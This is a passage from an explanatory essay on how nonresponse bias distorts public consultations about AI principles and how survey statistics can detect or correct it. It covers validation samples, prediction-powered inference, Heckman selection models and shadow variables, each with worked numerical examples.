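A consultation could copy this design by asking each participant to vote on a few statements drawn at random. That would test predictions for statements people skip, but not for people who never take part. To test predictions for them, a developer needs to ask a random sample of people, called a validation sample. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains that a random validation sample supports valid conclusions even when a model's predictions are arbitrarily biased. Without one, the conclusions rest on assumptions about how the model behaves. But some of the people sampled will refuse to answer, and whether they refuse may also depend on their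 opinions.

### Comparisons that can reveal bias

The best-known test of missing data, which the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988, compares people who have different patterns of gaps. It calculates

$$d^2 = \sum_{r} n_r\,(\bar{y}_r-\hat{\mu}_r)^{\top}\,\hat{\Sigma}_r^{-1}\,(\bar{y}_r-\hat{\mu}_r)$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of people with pattern $r$, $\bar{y}_r$ is their average answer to each question they answered, and $\hat{\mu}_r$ is the estimated average for everyone on those questions. The matrix $\hat{\Sigma}_r$ records how much the answers vary and how closely they are related. If $d^2$ is too large to be due to chance, the answers are not missing completely at random (MCAR).

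Suppose 1,000 people say whether they trust AI companies, and 600 of them then vote on a principle. If 70% of the voters and 55% of the nonvoters trust the companies, the test rejects MCAR. The missing votes could still be MAR, because trust might fully explain who voted. If both groups trust the companies equally, the test does not reject MCAR, but the nonvoters may still dislike the principle more than the voters do.

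People who answered no questions add nothing to $d^2$, so the test does not cover those who declined the invitation. It is also poorly suited to a large vote matrix, where almost every participant has a different pattern of gaps. On Polis, a rejection would be unsurprising because the platform uses earlier votes to choose which statements people see.

Known totals are more informative. A developer can ask participants how they voted in the last election and compare their answers with the result. This check assumes that people report their votes honestly, because false answers and selective silence can produce the same gap. It also assumes that the sample's views on the principle are representative if and only if its mix of voters is. The second assumption is safer when the known total concerns a similar question. For example, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used Mississippi's 2011 referendum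 on an anti-abortion measure to check methods for asking about sensitive subjects.

Linked records are more informative because they cover each person who stayed silent. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey about Norway's first COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, and could look up the earnings and employment of all of them. Of those invited online, 47% took part.

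Participants were better off than the public. Among those offered the largest reward for answering, 58% had a job after the lockdown began, about 8 percentage points more than in the whole population. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had been employed. An analyst who compared that 57% with the participants' 58% would have concluded that employment had hardly changed, when it had fallen by 7 points. Misreporting cannot explain the error, since participants' job figures also came from the records.

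Dutz and colleagues then reweighted the participants by age, gender, immigration status and schooling. Substantial bias remained, and some of it grew. In the group offered the largest reward, the share of people who had lost their jobs went from 2.1 percentage points too high to 4.6. A developer who had data on only those four traits could not have known that reweighting had increased this bias.

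However, records contain facts such as earnings and rarely contain opinions. A sample could match the public on employment and still contain too many people who like AI companies.

A cheaper method is to compare people who answered at once with people who answered only after reminders. If approval falls with each reminder, it may be lower still among those who never answer. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses this reasoning to develop a method that needs data only from respondents. The method assumes that people who never answer differ from early responders in the same direction as late responders do. This was true of earnings in Norway, where people who answered after the main reminder earned less than those who answered before it, and people who never answered also earned less on average.

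But opinions can change while a survey is running. If news of an AI accident breaks between the first invitation and the last reminder, late answers may be more hostile to AI because of it. Researchers cannot use response dates to separate that effect from a difference between the people who respond early and those who respond late.

### Encouraging a random group to answer

A developer can avoid the timing problem by sending two kinds of invitation at the same time and choosing at random who gets which. The two groups then hold the same opinions on average, so if their answers differ, the likely reason is that different kinds of people answered.

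This can distinguish two publics that look identical in a single survey. Suppose the developer invites two random groups of 1,000 people and offers the second group a payment that doubles each person's odds of answering.

| True public | Standard invitation | Invitation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% approve, and they answer more readily | 400 answers, 75% approve | 542 answers, 69% approve |
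| 75% approve, and everyone is equally likely to answer | 400 answers, 75% approve | 571 answers, 75% approve |

Approval falls to 69% in the first row because the payment brings in proportionally more of the people who disapprove. But with samples of this size, the developer would miss a 6-point drop about half the time at the usual 5% significance threshold, even though the original estimate is wrong by 25 points.

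*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) applied this idea to a March 2019 American survey by the polling firm Ipsos. The treatment discouraged people from answering, which works as well for the comparison as encouraging them. Ipsos randomly assigned 3,573 panel members to two groups. The 1,805 in the control group got political questions in the usual way, and 61% answered. The other 1,768 could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health. Only those who picked politics got the political questions, and 22% of the whole group answered them.

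Bailey's model of who answers is

$$\log\frac{P(R=1)}{P(R=0)} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_Z Z + \gamma_X X + \gamma_Y Y$$

where $Z$ is 1 for people who got the choice of topics and 0 for everyone else. If $\gamma_Y$ is zero, silence does not depend on the answer once traits are taken into account. The developer never sees $Y$ for silent people, but can still estimate $\gamma_Y$. For each candidate value, the model gives every respondent a probability of answering, and the program weights their answer by 1 divided by that probability. The right value of $\gamma_Y$ makes the weighted opinions in the two groups equal, as they should be after random assignment.

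On several questions, the estimates were far from those of ordinary weighting, which assumes MAR:

| Group and position | Ordinary weighting | Allowing silence to depend on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: "absolutely certain" to vote | 75% | about 57% |
| White Midwesterners: approve of Trump | 43% | 58% |
| Republicans: support the 2017 tax cuts | 64% | 48% |
| Democrats: Black athletes should not kneel during the anthem | 20% | 36% |
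| Republicans: Black athletes should not kneel during the anthem | 79% | 71% |

Bailey found little sign of bias in the whole sample on Trump's approval or on kneeling. Bias did appear within smaller groups, and on kneeling it ran in opposite directions in the two parties. Respondents were more partisan than the people who stayed silent, so the survey made the parties look further apart than they were. If the same happens in a consultation about AI, a check on the whole sample could miss it, and a developer who keeps only the principles that both sides support could discard some that both sides would accept.

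These estimates assume that the treatment changes the odds of answering by the same factor for people on both sides of a question, which is why the model has no term combining $Z$ and $Y$. If the payment in the payment example instead raised response rates from 60% to 72% among people who approve and from 20% to 24% among those who disapprove, measured approval would be 75% in both the paid and unpaid groups. The developer would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that there was no bias. A treatment that attracts mainly one side can also lead the developer to infer bias where there is none. For these reasons, Bailey treats the method as one diagnostic among several and not as a comprehensive test.

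One reason for caution about the 2019 survey is that 37 to 38% of people in each group never responded to Ipsos, so they presumably never saw the choice of topics. The treatment affected only people who had logged in, some of whom preferred to discuss sports or films. The model assumes that those who ignored the survey stayed away for similar reasons. Everyone in the study had also agreed to join a survey panel, which most people invited to a public consultation will not have done.

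The Norwegian survey shows how this assumption can fail. It randomly varied the reward for taking part, from nothing to a 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation rose from 46% with no reward to 52% with the largest rewards. The share of participants who said they had applied for unemployment benefits also rose, from 7.5% to 10.4%. Dutz and colleagues found differences between the reward groups on all four survey questions they examined, which is good evidence that silence was related to people's circumstances.

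But the rewards suggested the wrong direction for the bias. The people they attracted had earned an estimated $6,806 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,666 for people who took part without a reward. The people still missing earned less than participants, but an analyst looking at the effect of the rewards might conclude that they earned even more. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some people saw the invitation but thought the reward too small for their time, while others never saw it. Larger rewards bring in the first group, and reminders bring in the second. In Norway, the two groups differed from other participants in opposite directions. A developer who varies only the reward can therefore learn that silence biases the estimate and still correct it in the wrong direction.

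### Checks that need no human answers

Some checks test only whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other. If a model predicts that 60% of men and 70% of women support a principle, its prediction for men and women combined has to be between 60% and 70%.

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) turns this rule into a test. Language models rated how much harm various claims could do to particular groups of people on a six-point scale, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. In the weak version of the test, the average person's rating has to fall between the other two on a set share of the claims. The strong version also requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average every time. For example, suppose a model rates two claims at 2 as a man and at 4 as a woman. If it rates the first claim at 3 as an average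 person, that implies a public that is half men. A rating of 2.2 on the second implies 90% men, so the two averages cannot describe the same public.

Most models did badly when Neumann and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, prompt and divisive topic, such as abortion or illegal immigration. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test when it required 80% of the claims to comply, and 19 passed the strong test.

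They also checked the models against two common-sense expectations, that men and women should rate "A circle is round" the same and claims about abortion differently. None of the nine models met both. The newest was GPT-5-mini, so current models may do better. Training one older model on a small set of human ratings made it meet both expectations, but lowered its score on the weak consistency test from 44% to 19%.

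Failing the consistency test is a good reason to reject a model, because no real public could hold the opinions it predicts. Passing is much weaker evidence, and Neumann and colleagues say it shows only that a method is viable enough to test further. A model that perfectly copied the 400 people who answered in the earlier example would pass both versions of the test but still overstate approval by 25 points. It would pass because those people are a real group with a fixed mix of men and women. Checks against expectations can miss the same error if the developer's expectations come from earlier polls that the same kinds of people declined to answer.

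## When bias can be corrected

To correct an estimate biased by silence, even a developer who knows about the bias needs either answers from some of the silent people or an assumption about them.

### Asking some of the silent people

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to rescue postal surveys that many people ignore. The researcher posts a questionnaire to everyone in the sample, waits for the replies, then sends interviewers to a random sample of the people who did not reply. Interviews cost far more than letters, but the researcher needs only a few of them. The estimate is

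$$\hat{p} = r\,\bar{y}_1 + (1-r)\,\bar{y}_2$$

where $r$ is the share of people who replied to the letter, $\bar{y}_1$ is the approval share among them, and $\bar{y}_2$ is the approval share among the people the interviewers spoke to.

In the example of 1,000 people, 400 answered and 75% of them approved, while true support was 50%. Suppose the developer picks 60 of the 600 silent people at random and all 60 answer. About 20 will approve, because a third of the silent people do. The estimate is then $0.4 \times 75\% + 0.6 \times 33\% = 50\%$, with a margin of error of about 7 points. With 120 interviews, the margin would be about 4.5 points.

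This works even when people's opinions affect whether they respond, and the developer doesn't need to know why people stayed silent. It requires a list of everyone the developer invited, which doesn't exist when responses come through an open website. People must also give an interviewer the same answer they would have given on their own. Someone who distrusts an AI company may soften that view when talking to the company's interviewer in person.

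Some people will refuse again, which is a harder problem. Suppose only 30 of the 60 answer, and supporters are again more willing to respond, so 14 of the 30 approve. A developer who treats these 30 as typical of the silent people gets an estimate of 58%. But the 30 who refused stand for 300 of the 1,000 people, and any number of those 300 could approve. Support is 44% if none do and 74% if all do, a range of 30 points before any sampling error. Contacting 120 people would not narrow this range if half still refused, so the developer should spend the money on persuading more of the original 60 to answer.

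A model can help researchers decide whom to ask. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) studies designs in which researchers have a cheap prediction for everyone and pay to measure some people in several waves. After each wave, the researchers can raise the chance of selection for the people whose answers would reduce the error most. The estimates remain valid because the researchers know these chances and weight people accordingly. In a single wave, someone with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten people. Everyone must keep some chance of selection, however confident the model is about them.

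Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* similarly suggests concentrating interviews where the model is least confident. The gain can be small. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 for half of the silent people and 0.5 for the other half. Dividing 60 interviews in proportion to those standard deviations, about 22 and 38, makes the variance of the estimate only 6% lower than it would be with 30 interviews in each half.

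### Correcting predictions with a random sample

Often the developer already has a model's prediction of how each person would answer. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) explains that treating these predictions as real answers can make the result wrong on average and the stated uncertainty too small. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) addresses both errors by asking a random validation sample the same question.

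Let $f(X)$ be the model's prediction for a person with traits $X$. Average opinion equals the average prediction plus the average error:

$$E[Y] = E[f(X)] + E[Y - f(X)]$$

This is true of any model, however bad. The developer can calculate the first term from the predictions for all $N$ people, and estimate the second from the $n$ people in the validation sample:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr)$$

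Suppose a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 people approve of a principle. The developer asks 400 of them, chosen at random, and 58% approve. The model had predicted 68% for those 400, which is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is $70 - 10 = 60\%$.

Rewriting the sum as $58 + (70 - 68)$ shows what the model contributes. The model's predictions were 2 points lower for the 400 than for everyone, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents, so the method raises the sample's 58% by 2 points.

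The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

With 10,000 predictions, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how much the errors vary. If the model predicts "yes" or "no" and is right for 80% of people, the error is 0 for them and 1 or −1 for everyone else. If the errors average −0.10, their variance is $0.20 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$. The answers have a variance of $0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.24$, so using the model reduces the margin of error from 4.8 points to 4.4.

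That is a small reward for a model with 80% accuracy. A later version of the method, called PPI++, adds a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust the model:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average answer in the validation sample, and $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the average predictions for everyone and for the sample. The variance is lowest when $\lambda$ is close to $\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)/\operatorname{Var}(f)$, which is about 0.6 in this example.

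| What the developer uses | Estimate | Margin of error | Number of random answers with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 answers alone | 58% | ±4.8 points | 400 |
| Answers and predictions, $\lambda = 1$ | 60% | ±4.4 points | about 490 |
| Answers and predictions, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 59% | ±3.9 points | about 600 |

If the model were right for only 75% of people, with the same average error, using it at full weight would give a slightly larger margin than ignoring it. Remesh's reported accuracy is 75 to 80%, so its predictions might help only if the weight is tuned.

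Survey statisticians had used the untuned formula for decades as the "difference estimator", as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. The paper lists three conditions for the method to be valid. The people asked must come from the same population as everyone else, with no selection. The developer must know the traits the model uses for every person. The developer must not have trained the model on the answers used to correct it.

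Platforms could easily break the last condition, because they train their models on the votes they collect. Song and colleagues tested the effect on housing data for which they knew all the true values. They trained a model on 2,000 records and reused 1,000 of them for the correction. For three of the four quantities they estimated, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time. When they trained the model only on the other 1,000 records, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. A developer with no separate training data can split the answers into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

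### How many respondents a model is worth

The value of a tuned model depends on $R^2$, the share of the variation in answers that its predictions explain. With far more predictions than answers, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1-R^2}$$

random answers. A model that explains 10% of the variation makes 1,000 answers worth about 1,110. Individual predictions that would be useless on their own can therefore still save some interviews. The gain is soon negligible, though. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with real answers, would explain 4% of the variation and add about 4% to the sample.

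Actual gains are in this range. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) combined two large American surveys with census data on more than three million people, and predicted 83 outcomes from traits such as age, education, occupation and income. For 37 questions in the 2022 General Social Survey, mostly about opinions, statistical models trained on earlier waves increased the effective sample size by 7.5% on average. The best language model increased it by 2.8%. The survey had 3,544 respondents, so these gains equal about 265 and 100 extra interviews. Health was easier to predict from demographics, with an average gain of 12.2% for the statistical models.

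Language models have an advantage on new questions, such as those about a principle that a participant wrote yesterday, because they don't need earlier answers to the same question. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 answers.

Tuning the model's weight matters more with small validation samples. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four ways of prompting or training a language model to simulate answers to three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without human answers, the estimated averages were wrong by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the approach. A tuned correction based on 100 human answers reduced the errors to between 3% and 5% and raised the effective sample size by 2% to 7%.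 With the model at full weight, the effective sample size fell by 32% to 43%, making the 100 answers equivalent to fewer than 70.

A developer with a few hundred human answers can train the model on some of them and use the rest to correct its estimates. Krsteski and colleagues found that using most of the answers for correction gave better estimates than using them all for training. The correction removes the model's average error even if the model learns nothing from those answers.

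Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measure how many respondents a model is worth on a new question that nobody has answered. For each old question that people have answered, they simulate answers with the model and build a confidence interval from the first $k$ of them, widened by a fixed factor. When $k$ is small, the intervals are wide and usually contain the human average. As $k$ grows, they shrink around the model's own average and begin to miss the human one. The model's worth in respondents is the largest $k$ at which the intervals still usually contain the human average, adjusted for the widening.

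GPT-4o did best of eight models on 385 opinion questions from American surveys, where its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On school mathematics questions, no model matched much more than 20 people. The newest model in the test was GPT-5 mini, so current ones may do better. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on a question that divides the public evenly, and simulating more answers would not reduce the model's comparable error. The estimate of 58 applies only to questions like those in the test, and it measures how well the model represents people who answer surveys, since they supplied the human averages.

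Each correction also applies only to the quantity that the developer checked. In a validation sample of 400, a group that makes up 5% of the public has about 20 members, so an estimate based on their answers alone has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Errors of that size would badly distort a rule like Remesh's, which scores a statement by its support in the group that favours it least.

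A consultation also needs a separate correction for every statement. Collecting 400 random votes on each of 275 statements takes 110,000 votes, or 2,750 people casting 40 each. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier surveys to forecast how much error the model will leave in each question, then dividing a fixed number of human answers between the questions accordingly. To minimise the total variance, the number of answers to each question should be proportional to the standard deviation of its remaining error, so a statement with four times the error variance of another should get twice as many votes.

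### When the people who answer choose themselves

All these results assume that the validation sample is random. If people decide for themselves whether to answer, the developer measures the model's average error among those who do, and the estimate is wrong by

$$E[Y - f \mid R=1] - E[Y - f]$$

The correction works if the model's average error is the same for people who answer as for everyone. Selecting respondents at random makes this true, apart from chance differences, but a high accuracy score does not.

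In the 1,000-person example, a model trained on volunteers' answers has an average error of zero among new volunteers of the same kind. The correction is therefore zero, and the estimate stays 25 points too high.

A much better model would remove most of this error. Suppose a model built from other data correctly identifies 90% of supporters and 90% of opponents, whether or not they answer. It predicts 50% approval among all 1,000 people and 70% among the 400 who answer, but 75% of those 400 actually approve. At full weight, the estimate is $50 + (75 - 70) = 55\%$, only 5 points above the true value of 50%.

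Tuning the weight undoes part of that improvement. The usual rule picks the weight that minimises random error, about 0.7 here, and the estimate becomes $75 - 0.7 \times 20 = 61\%$. The rule assumes that the 20-point difference in predictions arose by chance. A random sample of 400 from these 1,000 people would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points, so a developer who sees 20 should suspect selection bias and not simply tune the weight.

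Song and colleagues simulated selection of this kind with their housing data. They made expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely as others to have a known price, then estimated how prices related to income, night-time lighting and road length. Five versions of prediction-powered inference and an ordinary analysis of the known prices all gave biased results. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

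These estimates were slopes, but unlike the slopes in Holtdirk and colleagues' experiment, they weren't protected from selection bias, because selection depended on price, the outcome that the other variables were meant to explain.

Interviewing a random sample of the silent people solves this problem, and the developer can combine the interviews with a model's predictions to get a more precise estimate. If the model explained a third of the variation in their opinions, 60 interviews would give a margin of error of about 5.5 points instead of 7.

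### Reweighting people by their traits

A developer who can't reach the people who didn't answer has to rely on assumptions about them. The most common assumption is that, among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone answers is unrelated to their opinion (missing at random, or MAR). The developer then weights each person who answered by 1 divided by the response rate among people with the same traits.

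In the earlier example with two age groups of 500, 60% of the younger people answered and 20% of the older ones. Each younger respondent therefore counts as 1.67 people and each older one as 5. The 240 younger and 40 older supporters count as 400 and 200, which is 600 out of 1,000 people, so the estimate is the correct 60%.

Developers can combine weighting with predictions. In *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys*, Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) study an estimator that, for a simple random sample of $n$ people, is

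$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{m}(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat{p}(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\hat{m}(X_i)$ is the predicted opinion and $\hat{p}(X_i)$ is the estimated chance of answering. This resembles prediction-powered inference, except that errors count for more when they come from people who rarely answer.

The estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that only one of the two models has to be right. Suppose the developer knows the response rates but wrongly predicts 70% support in both age groups. Support is 10 points higher than predicted among the 300 younger respondents and 30 points lower among the 100 older ones. Each group represents 500 people, so the average correction is −10 points, which brings the estimate to 60%. If the predictions are right but the response rates are wrong, the prediction errors average zero in each group, so the wrong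 weights don't bias the estimate.

Dagdoug and Haziza also show how to adjust the filled-in answers, without changing any real answers, so that the weighted average of the completed column equals the corrected estimate. This would suit a platform that publishes a completed vote matrix, because people who take a column's weighted average would get the corrected estimate.

Double robustness does not help if, among people with the same traits, whether they respond depends on their opinion. In the 1,000-person example, with no traits recorded, the estimated response rate is 40% and the predicted approval is 75% for everybody. Both models fit the recorded data perfectly, and the estimate is still 75%. Weighting by more traits can help, but not always, as the Norwegian survey showed.

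The method also works only if everyone has some chance of answering. If no one over 80 took part, weighting can't represent that age group. If two out of 100 people over 80 took part, each counts as 50 people, and one of them changing their mind moves the group's estimate by 50 percentage points.

*A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to data where different people have left different questions unanswered. The method hides some of the answers given by people who answered every question, predicts those answers, and uses the errors to correct the predictions for people whose answers are actually missing. Hardly anyone on a platform like Polis has responded to every statement, so a developer would have to pay some participants to complete the full list, or apply the method to a few statements at a time.

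### Modelling the decision to answer

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a correction that allows silence to depend on the answer. He was studying wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. For a consultation, let $Y$ be a person's support for a principle on a continuous scale. The model has two equations:

$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad R = 1 \ \text{ if } \ W\gamma + u > 0$$

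Here $W$ contains whatever affects answering, and $\varepsilon$ and $u$ represent everything the developer has not recorded. If people with high $\varepsilon$ also tend to have high $u$, supporters are more likely to answer than opponents with the same traits. Heckman assumed that the two terms jointly follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$. Average support among people who answer is then

$$E[Y \mid X, W, R=1] = X\beta + \rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(W\gamma)}{\Phi(W\gamma)}$$

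where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $W\gamma$ and $\Phi$ is the area to its left, which equals the response rate. The last term is the bias. Its fraction is 0.97 when 40% of people answer, 0.35 when 80% do, and approaches zero as the response rate approaches 100%.

Suppose the developer randomly sends half the public an ordinary invitation and the other half a more persistent one. The first group has a 40% response rate, and its respondents' average support is 7.0 on a ten-point scale. The second has an 80% response rate and an average of 6.4. Under the model, the 0.6-point difference comes from the change in the fraction from 0.97 to 0.35, so $\rho\sigma$ is about 0.97. Subtracting the second group's remaining bias gives $6.4 - 0.97 \times 0.35 = 6.1$ for the whole public.

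This result implies that the 20% who ignored even the persistent invitation have an average of about 4.7. No data support that number, which comes from extending the bell curve to people who never answered. If they are people who move house often, and in fact average 7, then the true figure for the public is 6.5 and the developer would have done better to leave the estimate at 6.4.

The bias is harder to correct when everything that affects whether people answer also affects their opinions. Without random variation in invitations, the developer can only use the slight curve in that fraction to separate the bias from the effects of the traits. The fraction is almost a straight line over a moderate range of response rates, so a small departure from the bell curve can change the estimate completely. As with the models of the Slovenian independence survey, a good fit to the data would not show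 whether the estimate was right.

### Variables that predict the opinion but not the silence

Randomised invitations affect whether people answer but not what they think. A *shadow variable*, as defined in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026), is instead something the developer knows about everyone that predicts their opinion. Among people with the same opinion and traits, it is unrelated to whether they answer.

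In the 1,000-person example, suppose everyone had earlier answered a question about a similar rule for search engines. Of those who approve of the new principle, 80% had supported the earlier rule, compared with 30% of those who disapprove. The developer sees this:

| Earlier answer | People invited | Answer "approve" | Answer "disapprove" | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the search rule | 550 | 240 | 30 | 280 |
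| Opposed the search rule | 450 | 60 | 70 | 320 |

Let $a$ be the response rate among people who approve of the new principle and $b$ the rate among people who disapprove. If the earlier answer is a valid shadow variable, these rates are the same in both rows. The supporters and opponents in each row must add up to the number of people invited:

$$\frac{240}{a} + \frac{30}{b} = 550 \qquad\qquad \frac{60}{a} + \frac{70}{b} = 450$$

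The solution is $a = 60\%$ and $b = 20\%$. The 300 people who answered "approve" therefore represent 500 people, and the estimate is 50%, which is correct. The shadow variable provides the equation that was missing when the developer had only the answers.

The correction fails if the earlier answer is related to whether people respond, even among those with the same opinion of the new principle. Suppose that, among people who share an opinion of the new principle, those who supported the search rule are 1.5 times as likely to answer as those who opposed it. If the total numbers of approving and disapproving answers stay the same, the equations give an estimate of 34%. The implied response rates, 88% and 15%, are possible, so the developer gets no warning that the correction has turned an estimate 25 points too high into one 16 points too low. Trust in AI companies would therefore be a risky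 shadow variable, because it probably affects both what people think of a principle and whether they open the invitation.

The variable must also predict the opinion well. If five of the approving answers had come from people who supported the search rule instead of people who opposed it, the estimate would have fallen by less than 2 points. If the earlier question had separated the two sides only weakly, with 55% of supporters and 45% of opponents in favour of the search rule, the same change would have moved the estimate by 7 points.

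Bücker shows that confidence intervals grow without limit as this relationship weakens, and that more data do little to help the computer search the full range of possible values. The weights can also make large datasets uninformative. In one simulation, two million records had an effective sample size of about 96,000, and estimates of this size ranged from 18,000 to 110,000 across three runs.

Good shadow variables are also hard to find. Bücker reanalysed a published study of credit scoring, where lenders observe repayment only for applicants they accept, and found no usable shadow variable. A sensible lender uses any trait that helps predict repayment to choose applicants, so that trait also affects whose repayment goes unobserved. A developer who invited only people whom a model expected to have strong views would face the same difficulty.

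Events after a person leaves no rating may be more promising. For systems that make a series of decisions, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses the situation that follows each decision as a shadow variable for a missing rating. For a chatbot, this could be whether the person comes back the next day. That variable would be valid only if, among equally satisfied people, those who leave ratings are no more likely to return than those who don't.

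Language models can create shadow variables from text. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses conversations between customers and service staff, where some customers leave no rating. A language model reads each conversation and estimates how satisfied the customer was. The estimate can be biased or noisy, as long as it is unrelated to who leaves a rating among customers with the same true rating. This condition roughly held in the paper's data, where the true ratings were known.

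Chen and colleagues calculate the range of averages that fit the data, so the variable doesn't have to be strong enough to give a single answer. In experiments with real conversations but partly simulated data, the ranges were about 89% narrower with the language model than without it. A developer could try this with users who have talked to a chatbot but not voted on its rules, although talkative users may be more willing to vote, which would violate the assumption.

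Persona simulation usually can't provide a shadow variable. If a model predicts an opinion from age, region and party alone, everyone who shares those traits gets the same prediction. Among those people, the prediction can't distinguish supporters from opponents, so it adds no information beyond the traits the developer has already taken into account.

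## When no correction is possible

Inference fails completely when neither the available data nor any defensible assumption narrows the estimate enough to decide whether to include a principle in the alignment target.

In the 1,000-person example, 300 people approved and 600 stayed silent, so true approval could be anything from 30% to 90%. A developer who requires 70% approval and has no other information can't decide, but one who requires only 25% can, because at least 30% approve. Whether the silence prevents a decision therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the data.

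*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) describes a medical version of the problem. Of 2,676 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. The researchers trained a model with each of ten ways of handling the unknown outcomes. The models did about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

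A developer studying opinions can often still ask people directly. This solves the problem when a group is missing from the data or a question is new. Asking helps less when people have no opinion yet, reject the question, act against their own wishes, or change their minds because of the AI system.

### Nobody like them ever answers

Corrections based on traits need every kind of person to have some chance of answering:

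$$P(R=1 \mid X=x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x$$

Statisticians call this condition *positivity* or overlap. Without it, there may be no respondents who share the traits of the people who didn't answer. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) points out that assuming answers are missing at random (MAR) doesn't help in that case.

*Positivity* (2022) distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from gaps built into the population. A sample of 500 might happen to include nobody over 80, in which case a larger sample will probably include some. But no sample size will help if the consultation runs only in an app that nobody over 80 has.

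The developer could try extending a trend. If support for a principle is 80% at age 30, 70% at 50 and 60% at 70, a straight line gives 50% at 90. But the trend might flatten or reverse among people who use chatbots mainly through a carer. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) makes the same point about HIV trials that admit only patients with immune-cell counts on one side of a threshold. Even the exact pattern among those patients would give researchers no information about patients on the other side.

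The missing group may be too small to change the result. If people over 80 make up 5% of the public and 74% of everyone else approves of a principle, overall approval is between 70.3% and 75.3%, so the principle passes a 70% cut-off whatever the over-80s think. Under a rule like Remesh's, which scores a principle by its approval in the least favourable group, we can't tell whether it passes, because the missing group's approval could be anything.

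*Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) discusses two responses. Researchers can drop or give less weight to people outside the overlap, or they can extrapolate to the whole population. Dropping people gives a more certain answer about a smaller group, which is a poor basis for a policy that will apply to everyone. Developers would do better to ask the people outside the overlap. Interviews with 100 randomly chosen people over 80 would replace a range of 0 to 100% with a margin of error of about 10 points, if they all answered.

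### The question is new

Overlap can also fail for statements. Remesh's model, STUMP, predicts a vote from $\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$, where $\mathbf{e}_j$ represents the meaning of statement $j$ and the program learns $\mathbf{u}_i$ from person $i$'s votes. Suppose a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is perpendicular to every statement $k$ that the person has voted on, so that $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{e}_k = 0$. Then

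$$(\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{v}) \cdot \mathbf{e}_k = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_k$$

The person's votes fit $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{v}$ equally well, but the two give different predictions for a new statement that lies partly in the direction $\mathbf{v}$. The program has to choose between them using other people's votes or a default. If nobody has voted on anything in that direction, only the default remains. The usual default is to set the person's preference in that direction to zero, which ignores whatever is new about the statement.

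Past opinions about wills might suggest that 80% of people would support an AI assistant continuing to manage a person's affairs after they die, while past opinions about AI systems acting alone might suggest 30%. The developer needs to know which comparison people will make, but can't learn that from their past opinions.

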